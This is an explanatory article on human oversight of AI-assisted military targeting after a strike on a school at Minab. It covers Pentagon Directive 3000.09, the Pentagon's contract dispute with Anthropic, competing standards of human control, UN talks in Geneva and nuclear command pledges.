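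In September, a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the Minab school strike was a war crime, citing the failure to take feasible precautions, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026). Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thought the mission could have said more to make a convincing case. If Sputnik's summary is complete, that criticism seems right, because inadequate checking establishes a violation but is weak evidence of what the people involved knew.

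Just Security considers a charge of dereliction of duty more realistic for American officers. Prosecutors would have to prove that the accused had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and neglected it, but not that they meant to hit a school. The charge applies only to uniformed personnel, not to a civilian analyst who left a record unchanged or a contractor who set up the software.

Gary Corn, the former Joint Chiefs lawyer, told Lyngaas that investigators would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on any AI system involved. Völkerrechtsblog argues that the duty to verify therefore extends to the AI system. A commander can't personally test a computer-vision model, but can ask how often it is wrong and what it doesn't check. For example, it would have been useful to ask before the first day of the war whether the system warned users about old records.

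### Directive 3000.09 and "appropriate" judgment

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The directive doesn't define "appropriate". In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, the United States said that no single level of judgment suits every situation, and that judgment over the use of force doesn't require manual control of the weapon. People can exercise that judgment when they decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon. A captain who spends an hour writing the rules for an automatic missile defence could therefore meet the standard without approving any individual shot.

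The directive is more specific elsewhere, requiring realistic testing, trained operators and controls they can readily understand. Senior officials must also review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before use. But the directive doesn't require a person in the loop. A Pentagon official told Lyngaas that, under the directive, "a human operator has always been in the loop", which seems to conflict with the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon.

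The directive governs weapon systems. Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes weapons that point out potential targets to an operator, so it applies to recognition software inside an armed drone. If the same software runs on a separate platform and sends its results to an analyst, the directive's testing and review rules do not clearly apply. Yet the analyst may need the protection of those rules more, because the platform can supply targets to hundreds of weapons.

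The 2023 version was still in effect when Lyngaas wrote in the spring of 2026. The Pentagon can change it, like any of its directives, without a vote in Congress.

The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 emphasized speed. Völkerrechtsblog quotes Hegseth's promise to "eliminate bureaucratic barriers" and build an "AI-first" force. The strategy argued that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of imperfect alignment, meaning AI that doesn't fully do what its users intend. Its priority projects included AI agents for battle management and decision support, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes. The strategy did not repeal Directive 3000.09, but it sped up work on the type of software that the directive covers least.

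### The dispute with Anthropic

The strategy also directed officials to put "any lawful use" terms into AI contracts. Anthropic, whose model Claude runs in Maven, objected in February 2026. It insisted on two limits, one that would have kept Claude out of fully autonomous weapons and another concerning mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said current models were not reliable enough for such weapons, but accepted that they might one day be necessary for national defence.

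The Pentagon replied that it did not plan to use AI in weapons without human involvement, but that a supplier should not restrict lawful military uses. Hegseth later called Amodei an "ideological lunatic", and the two sides went to court.

The Pentagon has a fair point that an elected government, not a company, should decide how the armed forces fight. But "any lawful use" offers little reassurance that humans will make the decisions, since no specific law forbids fully autonomous weapons. At about the same time, OpenAI accepted different wording, which bars its models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. How much this forbids depends on the policy, and therefore on what the Pentagon considers appropriate.

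Anthropic objected to removing the person from the loop, so its limit would not have changed the approval of targets in Iran, where people made the final decisions. The evidence from Minab concerns what happens when a person remains in the loop.

### Control, judgment or command

Three standards compete to describe the human role.

Article 36, a British campaign group, introduced the term *meaningful human control* in 2013, and the Stop Killer Robots campaign and many governments have adopted it. In Article 36's account, people have meaningful control if the technology is predictable, they have accurate information about the target and its surroundings, they can act in time, and somebody is accountable. The main objection is that "meaningful" is vague enough to fit almost any arrangement. American diplomats have also argued that more human control over a weapon doesn't always protect civilians,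 because a self-guided missile may hit its target more accurately than one a person steers.

The United States prefers *appropriate human judgment*, the standard in Directive 3000.09. It is flexible enough to cover decisions about both a landmark that has stood for decades and a missile 20 seconds away. Critics object that the armed forces decide for themselves what is appropriate. A broad decision made hours earlier could count as judgment over an attack whose circumstances nobody foresaw.

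The Australian researcher Kate Devitt proposed *meaningful human command* in 2023 for operations that are too fast or too slow for continuous human attention. Commanders would set out in advance what a system may do, in a document modelled on the instructions patients write for their future medical care. This makes it clear who is responsible and gives that person time to think. But the instructions can become outdated, as target records can, and the commander who signed them may know nothing about the object the system attacks.

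An officer who has 45 seconds to approve a building as a target, and can see only the software's label, does not have meaningful control because the officer lacks accurate information about it. The approval could still meet the American standard if the Pentagon regarded such a quick decision as appropriate. The command standard shifts attention to the senior commander who ordered so many strikes in one day, which is useful because the officer did not choose the pace. The American and command standards work better for the captain with a minute to stop a missile, since nobody can study the evidence for each shot.

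Meaningful control is the most useful of the three for planned strikes on buildings, because it depends on what the person knew. But it sets no minimum review time or maximum age for the evidence, so one force could give its reviewers ten minutes and another ten seconds under the same standard.

### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Drafts of a possible agreement have combined the rival terms in the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The Diplomatic Insight's *How ‘Epic Fury’ Exposed International Humanitarian Law’s Fatal Gap* reports that experts provisionally agreed in November 2024 on a definition covering systems that can identify, select and engage targets without human intervention in those tasks. The definition does not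 cover a system that proposes a target and waits for approval.

The convention's review conference ended on 21 November 2026 with an agreement to develop an "instrument" on autonomous weapons within two years. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), a group of government experts will draft it and recommend whether it should be binding. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted states to conclude a binding instrument by the end of 2026.

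Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. Decisions require consensus, so one country can block them. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) adds that several formal meetings that week had to be cancelled because Russia objected over procedure.

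The UN's disarmament chief called the result a "significant achievement", but it is a modest one, since states have agreed to write something but not that it will be binding. Supporters of a treaty could turn to the UN General Assembly, which decides by vote and where 163 states backed a resolution in October in favour of negotiating an instrument. But a treaty would not bind the main military powers if they refused to join. Even the Red Cross's proposals, which would ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, do not cover software that informs a human decision.

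### Promises about nuclear weapons

Nuclear powers have made clearer promises. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France committed to keeping human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

The first promise is broader because it also covers the information that reaches the decision-maker. A state could replace an officer like Stanislav Petrov with software and still keep a promise that covered only the final decision.

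Both are political statements with no inspections, and Russia joined neither. They also leave unclear how much of the warning process AI may handle before human involvement becomes a formality.

### Which rules cover software that only proposes targets?

| Text | Legal force | Does it cover such software? |
|---|---|---|
| Duties to verify a target and cancel a mistaken attack | Binding, by treaty or custom | Yes, whatever tools the staff use |
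| Directive 3000.09 | Pentagon policy | Clearly only as part of a weapon system |
| Pentagon's AI principles of 2020 | Pentagon policy | Yes, but in general terms |
| Political declaration on military AI, launched by the United States in 2023 | Voluntary | Yes |
| Planned agreement on autonomous weapons | Undecided | Not under the 2024 definition, if a person approves each attack |
| US, British and French nuclear promise | Political | Yes, for nuclear decisions |

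The 2020 principles require "appropriate levels of judgment" from people who use AI of any kind, and call for data sources that staff can audit. The 2023 declaration, endorsed by more than 50 states, calls on governments to train users to understand a system's limits and to reduce automation bias. Neither document specifies how much training or time a reviewer should get. The European Union's AI Act has detailed rules on human oversight of high-risk systems, but exempts systems used only for military purposes.

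Oliverio reports that critics at a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026 warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate. Congress could apply the directive's requirements for testing and senior review to software that proposes targets. The tests would need to include outdated records to catch errors like the one at Minab.
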